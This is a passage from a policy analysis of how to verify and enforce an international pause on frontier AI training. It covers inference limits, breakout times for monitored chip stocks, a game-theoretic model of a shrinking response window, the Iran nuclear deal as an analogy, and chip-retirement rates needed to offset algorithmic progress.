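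Scher and colleagues recognized this problem but didn't think it was urgent. They considered it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to do research that mattered much. Similarly, *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, a December 2025 post on whether cryptography could prove that chips do only inference, sets aside the possibility that the models are already dangerous to run.

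These assumptions may not hold by the time a pause begins. In 2025, Scher and colleagues noted that some major technology companies said AI was writing a substantial fraction of their code. They also cited experts whose median forecasts for when AI research would be automated ranged from 2028 to 2033. They argue that once a model can do much of this research, governments have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures.

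A model could significantly help AI research well before it could run a whole research program. A pause would ban large experiments, so even some help in choosing and running small ones would be valuable.

Research by AI systems could make the compute overhang much larger. In the earlier example of a three-year pause, better methods doubled the capability per FLOP each year, and the company's first training run after the pause had 20 times the effective compute of its last run before it. If AI researchers quadrupled capability per FLOP each year instead, the first run would have 160 times the effective compute of that last run. This could happen even if the company obeyed the ban on training and used its chips only for inference and small experiments.

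The MIRI draft prohibits research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train, and the ban would also cover research done by AI systems. However, the draft enforces the ban mainly by monitoring human researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. If a few people could direct thousands of copies of a model to do this research, there would be far fewer researchers to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers.

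Governments may therefore need to limit inference as well. They could approve models individually instead of permitting every model that predates the pause. The example rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would require approval, perhaps after a standard set of tests, even for models that a company uses only internally. Individual approval seems the most practical limit, because inspectors could check it by re-running samples. But it would be unpopular, since the models best at AI research are probably also the ones customers most want to use.

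A second option is to permit the models but ban certain uses. Companies already monitor conversations for attempts to make biological weapons. AI research would be harder to recognize because much of it looks like ordinary programming, and checking for it would mean reading a lot of private work. Developers could also train models to refuse such requests. Scher and Thiergart thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years of work, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones.

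IFP proposes a conditional rule for the research that AI companies automate. Governments would decide in advance which activities carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move computing and staff to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. The rule would be less disruptive than a general limit on inference and would target the laboratories best placed to use AI research. But inspectors would still have to distinguish a company's own research from its customers' work, and some customers might be doing AI research too.

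None of these limits would affect models that people have already downloaded. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), there is no central point where anyone could monitor models running on consumers' own machines. Governments could restrict the large clusters that run many copies at once and keep the strongest unreleased models inside guarded data centers. They would still have to accept some AI-assisted research on small machines, and how much would depend on how capable the freely available models were when the pause began.

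## Breakout time: how quickly a monitored stock could train a frontier model

All these limits on use depend on the cooperation of the government that controls the building. If it tells the inspectors to leave, it still has the chips and can start training. Breakout time is the time between a party deciding to break a pause and finishing a prohibited frontier model. Other governments have to notice the violation, agree on a response and carry it out within that time. If the country has a million chips, they might have only a few weeks.

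The term "breakout time" comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not including the time to build the bomb. For AI, breakout time has to include the time needed to prepare the chips, because monitored chips aren't necessarily ready to train a model.

### The steps of a breakout

A government that breaks out has to take control of the chips, restore their links and software, prepare the data and methods, and train the model. Some of this work can overlap.

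A government could take control of chips on its own territory in a few hours by having police escort the inspectors out and sending an order to the companies that own the chips. It might take longer if those companies can go to court or their engineers refuse to cooperate.

The time needed to restore the links depends on how inspectors limited them. If a switch can restore full speed for loading models, as in Scher and Thiergart's pods, this would take almost no time. If technicians had removed the fast cables and network equipment, the government would have to recover or replace them and then test the whole cluster. xAI reportedly built the first 100,000-chip version of Colossus in 122 days. Reconnecting machines already in their racks should be much quicker, so a few weeks seems a reasonable guess.

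Data and methods are the easiest part to prepare in secret. A small team can collect text and write training code on ordinary computers, then test the code on a cluster too small to register. A careful government would finish this work before it expelled inspectors, so its rivals would gain no extra time to respond. A government that had obeyed a research ban for ten years would be slower, because its best engineers would have moved to other work and none of them would have trained a large model recently.

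### How long the training takes

The length of the training run follows from a simple formula:

training time = required FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that the chips actually reach. For a run the size of Grok 4's, on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, this gives

5×10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 9.89×10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days.

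One million chips would complete the run in about 15 days, and several companies have that many. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025, which would be roughly 1.6 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents. Countries have more. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A tenth of the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running would be 4 million, which on paper could complete the same run in less than four days.

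The formula underestimates training time on clusters this large. The chips divide each batch of examples, and developers can't keep enlarging the batch without wasting some of the work. With more chips, each one therefore has less to do between exchanges of updates and spends more of its time waiting. If utilization on a million chips fell to 20%, the run would take 29 days instead of 15. Reinforcement learning adds delays because the model has to finish its attempts at a problem before it can learn from them.

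Companies can avoid much of this waste by training on fewer chips for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in the size of training runs since 2018 to longer training times. A government in a hurry would probably accept the waste.

### How much computing a frontier model needs now

The required FLOP is the most uncertain number in the formula. AI companies usually keep these totals secret, and some of the best recent models seem to have needed much less than Grok 4.

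On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expected AI systems to speed up the search for more. He also said Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers to start at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold it previously supported.

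backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to matter. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's largest models may well have needed more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP and that the company's next big model might take 1.5×10²⁷. His guesses are probably the best public figures for those models.

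The table applies the formula to several sizes of run. The last column gives the number of H100-equivalents that would need a full year.

| Training run | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips | Chips that would need a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP (Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model) | 439 days | 44 days | 120,000 |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 146 days | 15 days | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (ceiling for most 2026 Claude models) | 29 days | 3 days | 8,000 |
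| 5×10²⁵ FLOP (Grok 4 after a tenfold efficiency gain) | 15 days | 1.5 days | 4,000 |

A tenfold gain in efficiency shortens training as much as having ten times as many chips. If such a gain also applied to the 10²⁶ FLOP models, 10,000 chips could train one in about a month. Chips that an inventory misses would then be a more serious threat than they seem today.

However, a country gains nothing by retraining a model it already has. If a pause began today, everyone would keep their existing models, and a violator would want something clearly better. Training a model with ten times the effective compute of Grok 4, for example, would take 146 days on a million chips with today's methods. A 100,000-chip cluster, which could match Grok 4 in five months, would need four years. The shorter times in the table therefore matter most for a country that starts behind, or for a pause in which methods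 keep improving.

A treaty could instead define a prohibited model by its results. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its final training. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's figures. Unlike a FLOP limit, a limit on loss wouldn't become looser as methods improved. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which happens afterward, so a developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model. Rivals would also need the developer's own test results to know its loss.

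### Time to detect, decide and act

Rivals don't get the whole breakout time to respond. A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty distinguished collecting evidence of cheating, judging how much the cheating matters, and taking countermeasures in time. Each of these steps takes up part of the breakout time.

An open breakout is easy to detect, because the inspectors know they have been thrown out. Detection takes much longer if a government leaves the inspectors in place and deceives them. In the earlier example, a monthly check had a 5% chance of finding a violation. A 146-day run would face about five checks, with a combined 23% chance of catching it. A 15-day run might not face any. Updates to the MIRI draft's chip register are due only every 90 days, so they wouldn't catch a 15-day run either.

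Judging the evidence can also be slow. The draft gives a suspected government five days to explain itself, which is a third of a 15-day training run. Governments that have spent years supporting a treaty will look for innocent explanations, because finding a violation would cause a crisis.

The response takes longest if it depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then escalate to other ways of disrupting the project. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. But the council took more than ten months to impose its first sanctions on Iran after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board reported the country in February 2006. Even prompt sanctions would have little effect on a training run that needs no imports and ends within a month. The remaining options are sabotage and military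 strikes, which governments can carry out in days if they have prepared for them. If the target were a nuclear-armed state, they might reasonably decide that the risk of war was worse than letting the training run finish.

A rival with more chips could also start its own run and finish first. Suppose a violator begins a 146-day run on 100,000 chips, and its rival finds out on day 60. With a million chips ready to use, the rival could complete a run of the same size by about day 75. This response is credible because it doesn't require attacking anyone. But it would end the pause, and both countries would be racing again with even less time for safety than before.

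### Gan's model of a shrinking window

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most developed analysis of how this response time changes during a pause. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, starts from the growing number of chips and asks how long two rival governments would both find it worthwhile to keep their agreement.

The model has a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Scher and colleagues estimate a similar gap between the United States and the nearest Chinese company. Capability ranges from 0 (AI automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI surpasses human scientists in every field). A country going at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, with or without a pause, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Gan took several of these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

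During the pause, both countries freeze their capability. If the follower secretly resumes its program, it advances in two ways:

follower's progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, meaning ideas that reach the follower from the leader. Gan sets δ so that diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month. At first it supplies 81% of the follower's progress, but it fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly on its own. For this reason a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that is standing still. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, and the gap at the start were G, the catch-up time would be

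T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a).

In the full model, the follower's research speeds up as computing grows. A follower that waits before cheating therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program, which Gan sets at zero in his main example. With no restart time, detecting cheating ten months after it begins would be soon enough if the follower started on the first day of the pause, but too late if it started a year in.

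A shorter window requires more monitoring, which costs money. Gan gives each government a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the leader catches a cheating follower in time, the leader restarts its own development and both get the payoff for racing. Cheating has no advantage if the chance of being caught within the window is at least 32%, because at 32% the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for complying.

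Neither government will accept monitoring that costs more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. In the table, the cost exceeds this limit during the second year.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying (limit 1.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | Yes |
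| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | No |

Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, but the cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time is 6.89 months. The governments could still deter cheating after that, though in the model they would rather race than do so.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, close to the end of the example's 36-month pause, while doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart, the date is earlier, at month 10.9. It is later, at month 25.5, if the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, because cooperation is then safer and both countries value it more.

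Gan says that the payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, and that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and to strategic control, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. But the direction of his result seems likely to be right. As long as computing grows during a pause, a government has less and less time to respond to cheating, and it can't tell this from its visible lead in capability.

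The follower's 12 months in the model include all the research it needs to reach the leader's level, which would probably take several rounds of experiments and training runs. The training formula covers only a single run, which could be over in two weeks. The leader already has the best methods, so one large run might be enough for it to pull further ahead. In the main example, Gan assumes a 12-month window for cheating by the leader. When he lets that window also shrink as computing grows, and counts a secret 12-month advance by the leader as decisive, cooperation fails at month 12.4.

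The deterrence in the model is also weaker than it may sound, because a 32% chance of getting caught in time leaves a 68% chance that a breakout succeeds. Governments that feared extinction would want much better odds. The burden of keeping a breakout's chance of success below 10% at the start of the pause would be about 5.2 on the same scale, more than three times what cooperation is worth to either country.

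Similar countries find it even harder to cooperate. A follower with as much computing as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and the two never reach an agreement at the baseline cost of monitoring. This is a difficulty for Plan A, which would publish new training methods and so tend to bring the two sides closer together. If both countries start with equal capability and computing, the outcome depends on how long a lead a cheater needs for a decisive advantage. Cooperation is never worthwhile if six months is enough, but it lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months.

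Gan also has to assume that overtaking the frozen leader is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the top of the scale first. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to gain a military advantage.

The threat to restart might not be believable either. In the scenario that supplies many of the model's inputs, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause had lowered that risk enough. Cooperation would then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

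### What a frozen stock would change

Cooperation has a time limit in this model because governments allow the chip stock to keep growing. The model assumes that the stock doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year, which is faster than the measured rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Using that rate in Gan's equations, with his other inputs unchanged, moves the end of cooperation from month 18.9 to about month 23.

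With no growth, the same equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months for as long as the pause lasts, so the monitoring that deterred cheating on the first day would still be enough ten years later. This is a strong argument for stopping new production, or at least for allowing only replacements.

The training formula shows the same benefit from freezing the stock. A country with a million chips could match Grok 4's training run in 15 days, and a freeze would keep it at 15 days. If the stock instead grew 2.5-fold each year, it would reach almost 16 million chips after three years, and the run would on paper take less than a day.

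But 15 days is very short, and a freeze can't lengthen it. More efficient algorithms would shorten it, as new chips would. Gan doesn't account for researchers who keep publishing such algorithms, because he assumes that both countries stop improving their models. To lengthen the breakout time, governments would have to put some of the chips out of reach.

### What happened to Iran's centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers tried to do this with uranium. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and a country with more of them can make material for a bomb sooner. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 installed, roughly half of them running, and about 10 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The Obama administration estimated that Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months.

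Under the deal, Iran kept 6,104 centrifuges, only 5,060 of which could enrich uranium. It also reduced its enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, too little for a bomb even with further enrichment, and shipped most of the rest to Russia. The administration estimated that breakout time rose to at least a year.

Removing two-thirds of the centrifuges would by itself have roughly tripled the breakout time, to between six and nine months. Much of the remaining gain came from removing the uranium, because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done.

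AI chips resemble the centrifuges in this comparison, and existing models and training methods resemble the uranium. Shipping the models and methods abroad wouldn't remove them from a country, since anyone can keep a copy. A violator could continue training an existing model, which Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic already do with some of their own models. If a country had a model the size of Grok 4 and wanted one with twice the training compute, it might need only the second half of the run. On a million chips, that would take 15 days instead of 29.

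Iran put the 13,000 or so centrifuges it removed into storage at Natanz, its main enrichment site, rather than destroying them. International inspectors sealed and monitored them, and Iran could take machines out to replace broken ones. This made the deal easier for Iran to accept, because it gave up much less than it would have by scrapping them.

The United States left the deal in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits and to reinstall stored centrifuges, including advanced ones that enrich uranium several times faster than its older type. It also built new centrifuges and accumulated uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. In early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

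The stored centrifuges contributed less to this decline than the new machines and the enriched uranium did, but they show how little a seal does once a government has decided to break it. Inspectors reported the early violations promptly, and other governments had months to respond but couldn't agree on how to bring Iran back into compliance. Storing switched-off AI chips in a sealed warehouse would have much the same weakness. It would lengthen breakout time only by the time needed to reinstall the chips, probably weeks or a few months, and a government could start at any time.

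A pause would also need far deeper cuts than Iran made. Cutting a stock of a million chips by two-thirds would only raise the time for a training run of Grok 4's size from 15 days to 44. Raising it to a year would require cutting the stock by 96%, to 40,000 chips.

### Putting chips where a rival can reach them

Governments could leave the chips working but make sure a violator would quickly lose them. Plan A includes several versions of this, mainly for chips made after the deal. It suggests putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could seize or destroy them if the deal collapsed. Its supporters call this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

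For existing chips, the difficulty is again that so many would have to move. If China had 4 million H100-equivalents and moved 3 million abroad, the remaining million could complete a run of Grok 4's size in 15 days, up from less than four. To make the run take a year, China would have to move 99% of its chips. The host country would also need new buildings and power plants, which could take years.

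Friedman objects that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. They would bargain over access to the technology and ask for security guarantees, and the sites they host would be targets. He also doubts that making each side's chips vulnerable would stabilize the agreement.

This doubt seems justified. Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side expects to be able to retaliate after an attack. Data centers can't retaliate, and a country that loses its chips in a surprise attack also loses the means to catch up. In a crisis, each government might therefore want to strike first, especially if it suspected the other had hidden chips at home. The risk would be lower if both sides kept roughly equal numbers of chips within each other's reach and neither could destroy them all at once.

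Hosting the chips in a neutral third country would be less provocative than putting them next to a rival's army. The host would control the power supply and could shut a site down if either side broke the rules. A violator would then have to ship the chips home and install them somewhere with enough electricity. If this took as long as building the first Colossus, it would add about four months to the breakout time. But the host could also seize the chips or give in to pressure from the stronger side. Spreading the sites over several countries would reduce these risks but give inspectors more places to watch.

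Shared off-switches would not require moving any chips. They could work like Plan A's kill switches, or the chips could run on expiring permits that both governments have to renew. If permits lasted a week, even a 15-day training run would fail if either government refused to renew them. Permits seem safer against a violator who blocks the signal to stop, but a technical fault or a political quarrel could shut down services that hospitals and banks depend on.

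An off-switch could also help a violator. A government that planned to break out could disable the switch on its own chips, then turn off its rival's chips on the same day. The rival would lose its AI services and its best means of responding. To prevent this, the switch would have to be as hard to remove as to forge, and engineers are still years from that level of security on existing chips. Hackers who stole the codes could do similar damage to both sides.

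All of these measures make an agreement more fragile in some way, so they are probably best combined with limits on the number of chips each side holds. A failed switch or a host that changes sides matters less if it would still take a year to train anything dangerous on the chips at stake.

### Why the MIRI draft keeps the chips

Destroying the chips, along with the factories that make them, would lengthen breakout time more than any of these measures. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, giving others plenty of time to intervene. Their draft would still keep the chips, though they acknowledge that this could make breakout time too short.

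They give two main reasons. People could keep using existing AI models, which need chips to run, and governments would find the agreement easier to accept. They also expect that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the rules, would be enough to stop a rogue state from building superintelligence. They describe the choice as an attempt to balance benefits and drawbacks and admit they may not have found the best balance.

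The argument about enforcement is convincing for a small country. A state with 20,000 chips would need two years to match Grok 4's training run, and a coalition led by the United States and China could cut off its supplies or destroy its data center long before that. The argument is much less convincing for the United States and China, because each could complete such a run in weeks and has nuclear weapons to deter a strike. If one of them broke out, sanctions would come too late, and the other would most likely respond by starting to train as well.

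Destroying all the declared chips would make open breakouts much slower, but it would also make hidden chips more valuable. If the world had no other AI chips, a secret cluster of 100,000 would be the most powerful in existence, and nobody could quickly build anything to match it. The same cluster would give its owner much less of an advantage if millions of chips remained in declared facilities, because others could respond by training their own models. Full decommissioning would therefore work best after a very thorough search for hidden chips.

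Governments could also keep enough chips to run the existing models and destroy the rest. This would preserve most of the benefits that Scher and colleagues want to protect, but governments would have to keep very few chips to lengthen breakout time much. OpenAI alone was using at least 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the whole United States kept only that many, it could still match Grok 4's training run in about nine days.

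## How fast chips would have to be retired to offset better algorithms

Even a deep cut in the number of chips would lose its effect as algorithms improved. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing, that offsets scrapping half the chips. A government that wanted to hold effective compute constant without restricting research would have to keep retiring chips. At the pace of progress usually assumed in this debate, it would have to retire two-thirds of its remaining chips each year.

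### The break-even rate

Let a be the factor by which methods improve in a year, so that a = 2 means a given capability needs half as much computing as it did a year earlier. If governments retire a fraction r of the chips each year, effective compute changes each year by a factor of

(1 − r) × a.

It stays level when this product equals 1, which gives

r = 1 − 1/a.

The table applies this formula to the roughly 40 million H100-equivalents now running. The last column shows how many chips could do the work that takes 100,000 chips today, after methods have improved for five years.

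| Yearly gain (a) | Chips to retire each year | Share left after five years | Number left | Chips matching 100,000 of today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 13% | 5.3 million | 13,000 |
| 2 | 50% | 3% | 1.25 million | 3,100 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.4% | 165,000 | 410 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.001% | 400 | 1 |

At a = 3, the world would be down to 1.6 million chips in less than three years, which is about what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. After five years, it would have fewer chips than the first Colossus had. Scrapping 90% of the stock at once would offset only about two years of algorithmic progress at a = 3, and less than six years at a = 1.5.

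Better methods also shrink the clusters that inspectors have to find. At a = 3, the 16-chip limit that Scher and colleagues propose would have to drop to about 5 after one year and to less than one after three. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Retiring declared chips does not limit what hidden chips can do. Suppose 1.5% of the stock, or 600,000 chips, stays hidden while governments retire two-thirds of the declared chips every year. The hidden chips would outnumber the remaining declared ones in under four years, and better algorithms would let each hidden chip do far more than it could at the start.

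### How fast methods have improved

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well the models predicted standard samples of Wikipedia and newspaper text. Their starting point was a known scaling law, in which a model's error falls as its number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) grow:

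error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants are fitted to data. Ho and colleagues add the date to the formula. They treat a newer model as if it had more parameters and training data than it really has, by a factor that grows steadily each year.

By this method, the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year (a ≈ 2.8). The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold. This one study is therefore compatible with a break-even retirement rate anywhere from 45% to 81% a year.

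Even that range may be too narrow. The method assumes that all developers have equally good techniques at any given time, which is clearly false. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho conceded that correcting this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, and called the objection potentially devastating.

The study also leaves out post-training (everything done to a model after its initial training, including reinforcement learning). Estimates that capture some of it tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), another paper by Ho and colleagues, combines many tests into one scale and estimates about sixfold a year, with a range from 2 to 50. Ho's best guess for training as a whole is tenfold, with an 80% range also from 2 to 50, though he indicates that this guess is very rough.

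The highest of the main estimates is from Scher (2025), the MIRI draft's lead author, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He measured how quickly the least computing needed to reach each level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025. It fell 16-fold a year by one way of averaging the results and about 60-fold by another. His overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. As a check, he compared two Chinese models released seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and had used about a tenth of the computing, which works out to about 40-fold a year.

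A critic replied that the method can't be reliable because its results for different capability levels range from twofold to 30,000-fold. He also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on the tests. But he agreed that threefold was too low for what Scher was measuring.

Scher measured catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. They can do this partly by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, but distillation doesn't take anyone past the strongest existing model. For a sudden jump beyond today's models, the relevant rate is that of progress at the frontier, which is harder to measure and may well be slower. The catch-up rate matters more for models that companies have kept private, because faster catch-up would let a hidden cluster reproduce them sooner.

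Some lower estimates come from different evidence. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the cost of running models at a given level of performance. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes a fall in cost of about threefold a year to better algorithms. That estimate is for inference rather than training, so its agreement with Ho and colleagues may be partly luck. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

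Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran experiments instead of comparing published models. They trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Efficiency rose only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better text contributed a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.

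| Evidence | Yearly gain | Break-even retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with small models | 1.57 | 36% |
| Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 65% |
| Cost of running models | 3 | 67% |
| Combined tests of capability | 6 | 83% |
| Ho's guess for all training | 10 | 90% |
| Scher's guess for catch-up | 20 | 95% |

A government planning a pause would have to allow for at least the range from 1.5 to 10. Even the lowest figure in the table would mean retiring more than a third of the world's AI chips every year.

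### Whether a pause would slow research

Algorithms may not keep improving at past rates during a pause, because developers found and exploited many of the past gains while their training runs were growing quickly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. Most improvements helped about equally at every model size tested, but together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

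The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. According to Epoch AI's summary, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data together accounted for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. The total gain was 2.1-fold a year.

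If this is right, a ban on large runs would slow progress because developers would no longer get the extra gains that come with size and would struggle to discover methods that look unimpressive in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on computing, including legal ones, "may substantially slow AI algorithmic progress". Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* roughly estimates that in runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubles about every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. Nearly all of that is due to the transformer, so the rate would be far lower without another discovery of that kind.

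This would also make retirement more effective than the formula suggests. A method that works best in huge training runs loses some of its value when nobody has enough chips for one. But developers could still get that gain in a large run after the pause.

The evidence is thin because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions depend on extrapolating their results to up to 100,000 times as much compute. It's also unclear whether the limits in the MIRI draft are low enough to produce this effect. Gundlach and colleagues take 1.3×10²² FLOP as their typical budget for a notable model in 2023, which is only slightly above the size at which runs would need approval. Researchers could therefore still test many ideas at close to that scale without approval.

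### What could speed it up

Improving training data may need even less computing. Patel and Han report the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could train small models on different data and see which does best. If data has driven most of the recent gains, AI systems could keep making such gains during a pause without any large training runs. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that developers might automate this kind of work relatively early, and that the amount of monitored computing would then have to grow faster.

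How much automated research could raise efficiency depends on the returns to research. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency, the AIs doing the research could improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Existing estimates of the return fall both above and below that threshold. Ho doubts this acceleration would happen, because he expects a shortage of computing power to hold the AIs back, but he gives roughly a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold gain in a single year. Offsetting a gain that large would require destroying all but one in every 100,000 chips.

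Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell is more cautious about predicting one, because millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results.

Researchers have only begun to measure this directly. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labor. METR then spent more than $10,000 on attempts by AI agents, and the preliminary results were weak. One contest is weak evidence about AI research as a whole, and the agents have improved since.

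A single discovery could also make any retirement schedule too slow. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. To offset another discovery of that size, governments would have to retire 86% of their chips at once, probably with little warning. Scher and colleagues worry about approaches outside deep learning, the family of methods behind all current frontier models. Such an approach might need so little computing that no realistic amount of retirement would help.

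### Waiting for chips to wear out

The gentlest way to shrink the stock would be to stop making new chips and let the old ones fail. The best public figures on failures come from Meta, which trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about half of them caused by faulty chips or their memory. If each of those faults had ruined a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips a year. The true loss was probably lower, since some chips work again after a restart or repair.

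Scher and colleagues write that the life cycle of AI chips "is typically only a few years", and large cloud companies have generally written off their servers over five or six years. These periods mostly reflect how soon newer chips make better use of the same electricity and floor space. In a pause without new chips, owners would no longer have that reason to replace old ones. Google said in late 2025 that some of its TPUs were seven or eight years old and still fully in use.

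The table compares two simple cases of natural loss with the share of chips that could remain at break-even. The five-year column assumes sales had been growing 2.5-fold a year before the pause, so most chips were new when it began.

| Years without new chips | Left if 9% fail each year | Left if each chip lasts five years | Break-even at a = 1.5 | Break-even at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 97% | 67% | 33% |
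| 2 | 83% | 94% | 44% | 11% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% | 30% | 4% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% | 20% | 1% |
| 5 | 62% | 0% | 13% | 0.4% |

In the first four years, chips would wear out much too slowly to offset better algorithms. If algorithms doubled in efficiency each year and every chip lasted exactly five years, effective compute would be almost ten times its starting level after four years. It would fall to zero in the fifth year, but only because of the assumed fixed lifespan. Real chips would fail over a much longer period. Losing a steady 9% of chips a year would offset only a 10% yearly improvement in algorithms, which is well below any of the estimates above.

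Owners would also have strong reasons to keep old chips working. They could run the chips less hard, leave some switched off as spares, and take power supplies, cooling parts and network cards from broken servers. Repairing the chip itself is harder, but a market for such repairs already exists. Reuters reported in 2025 that one Chinese firm was repairing up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month, although the United States had banned their sale to China.

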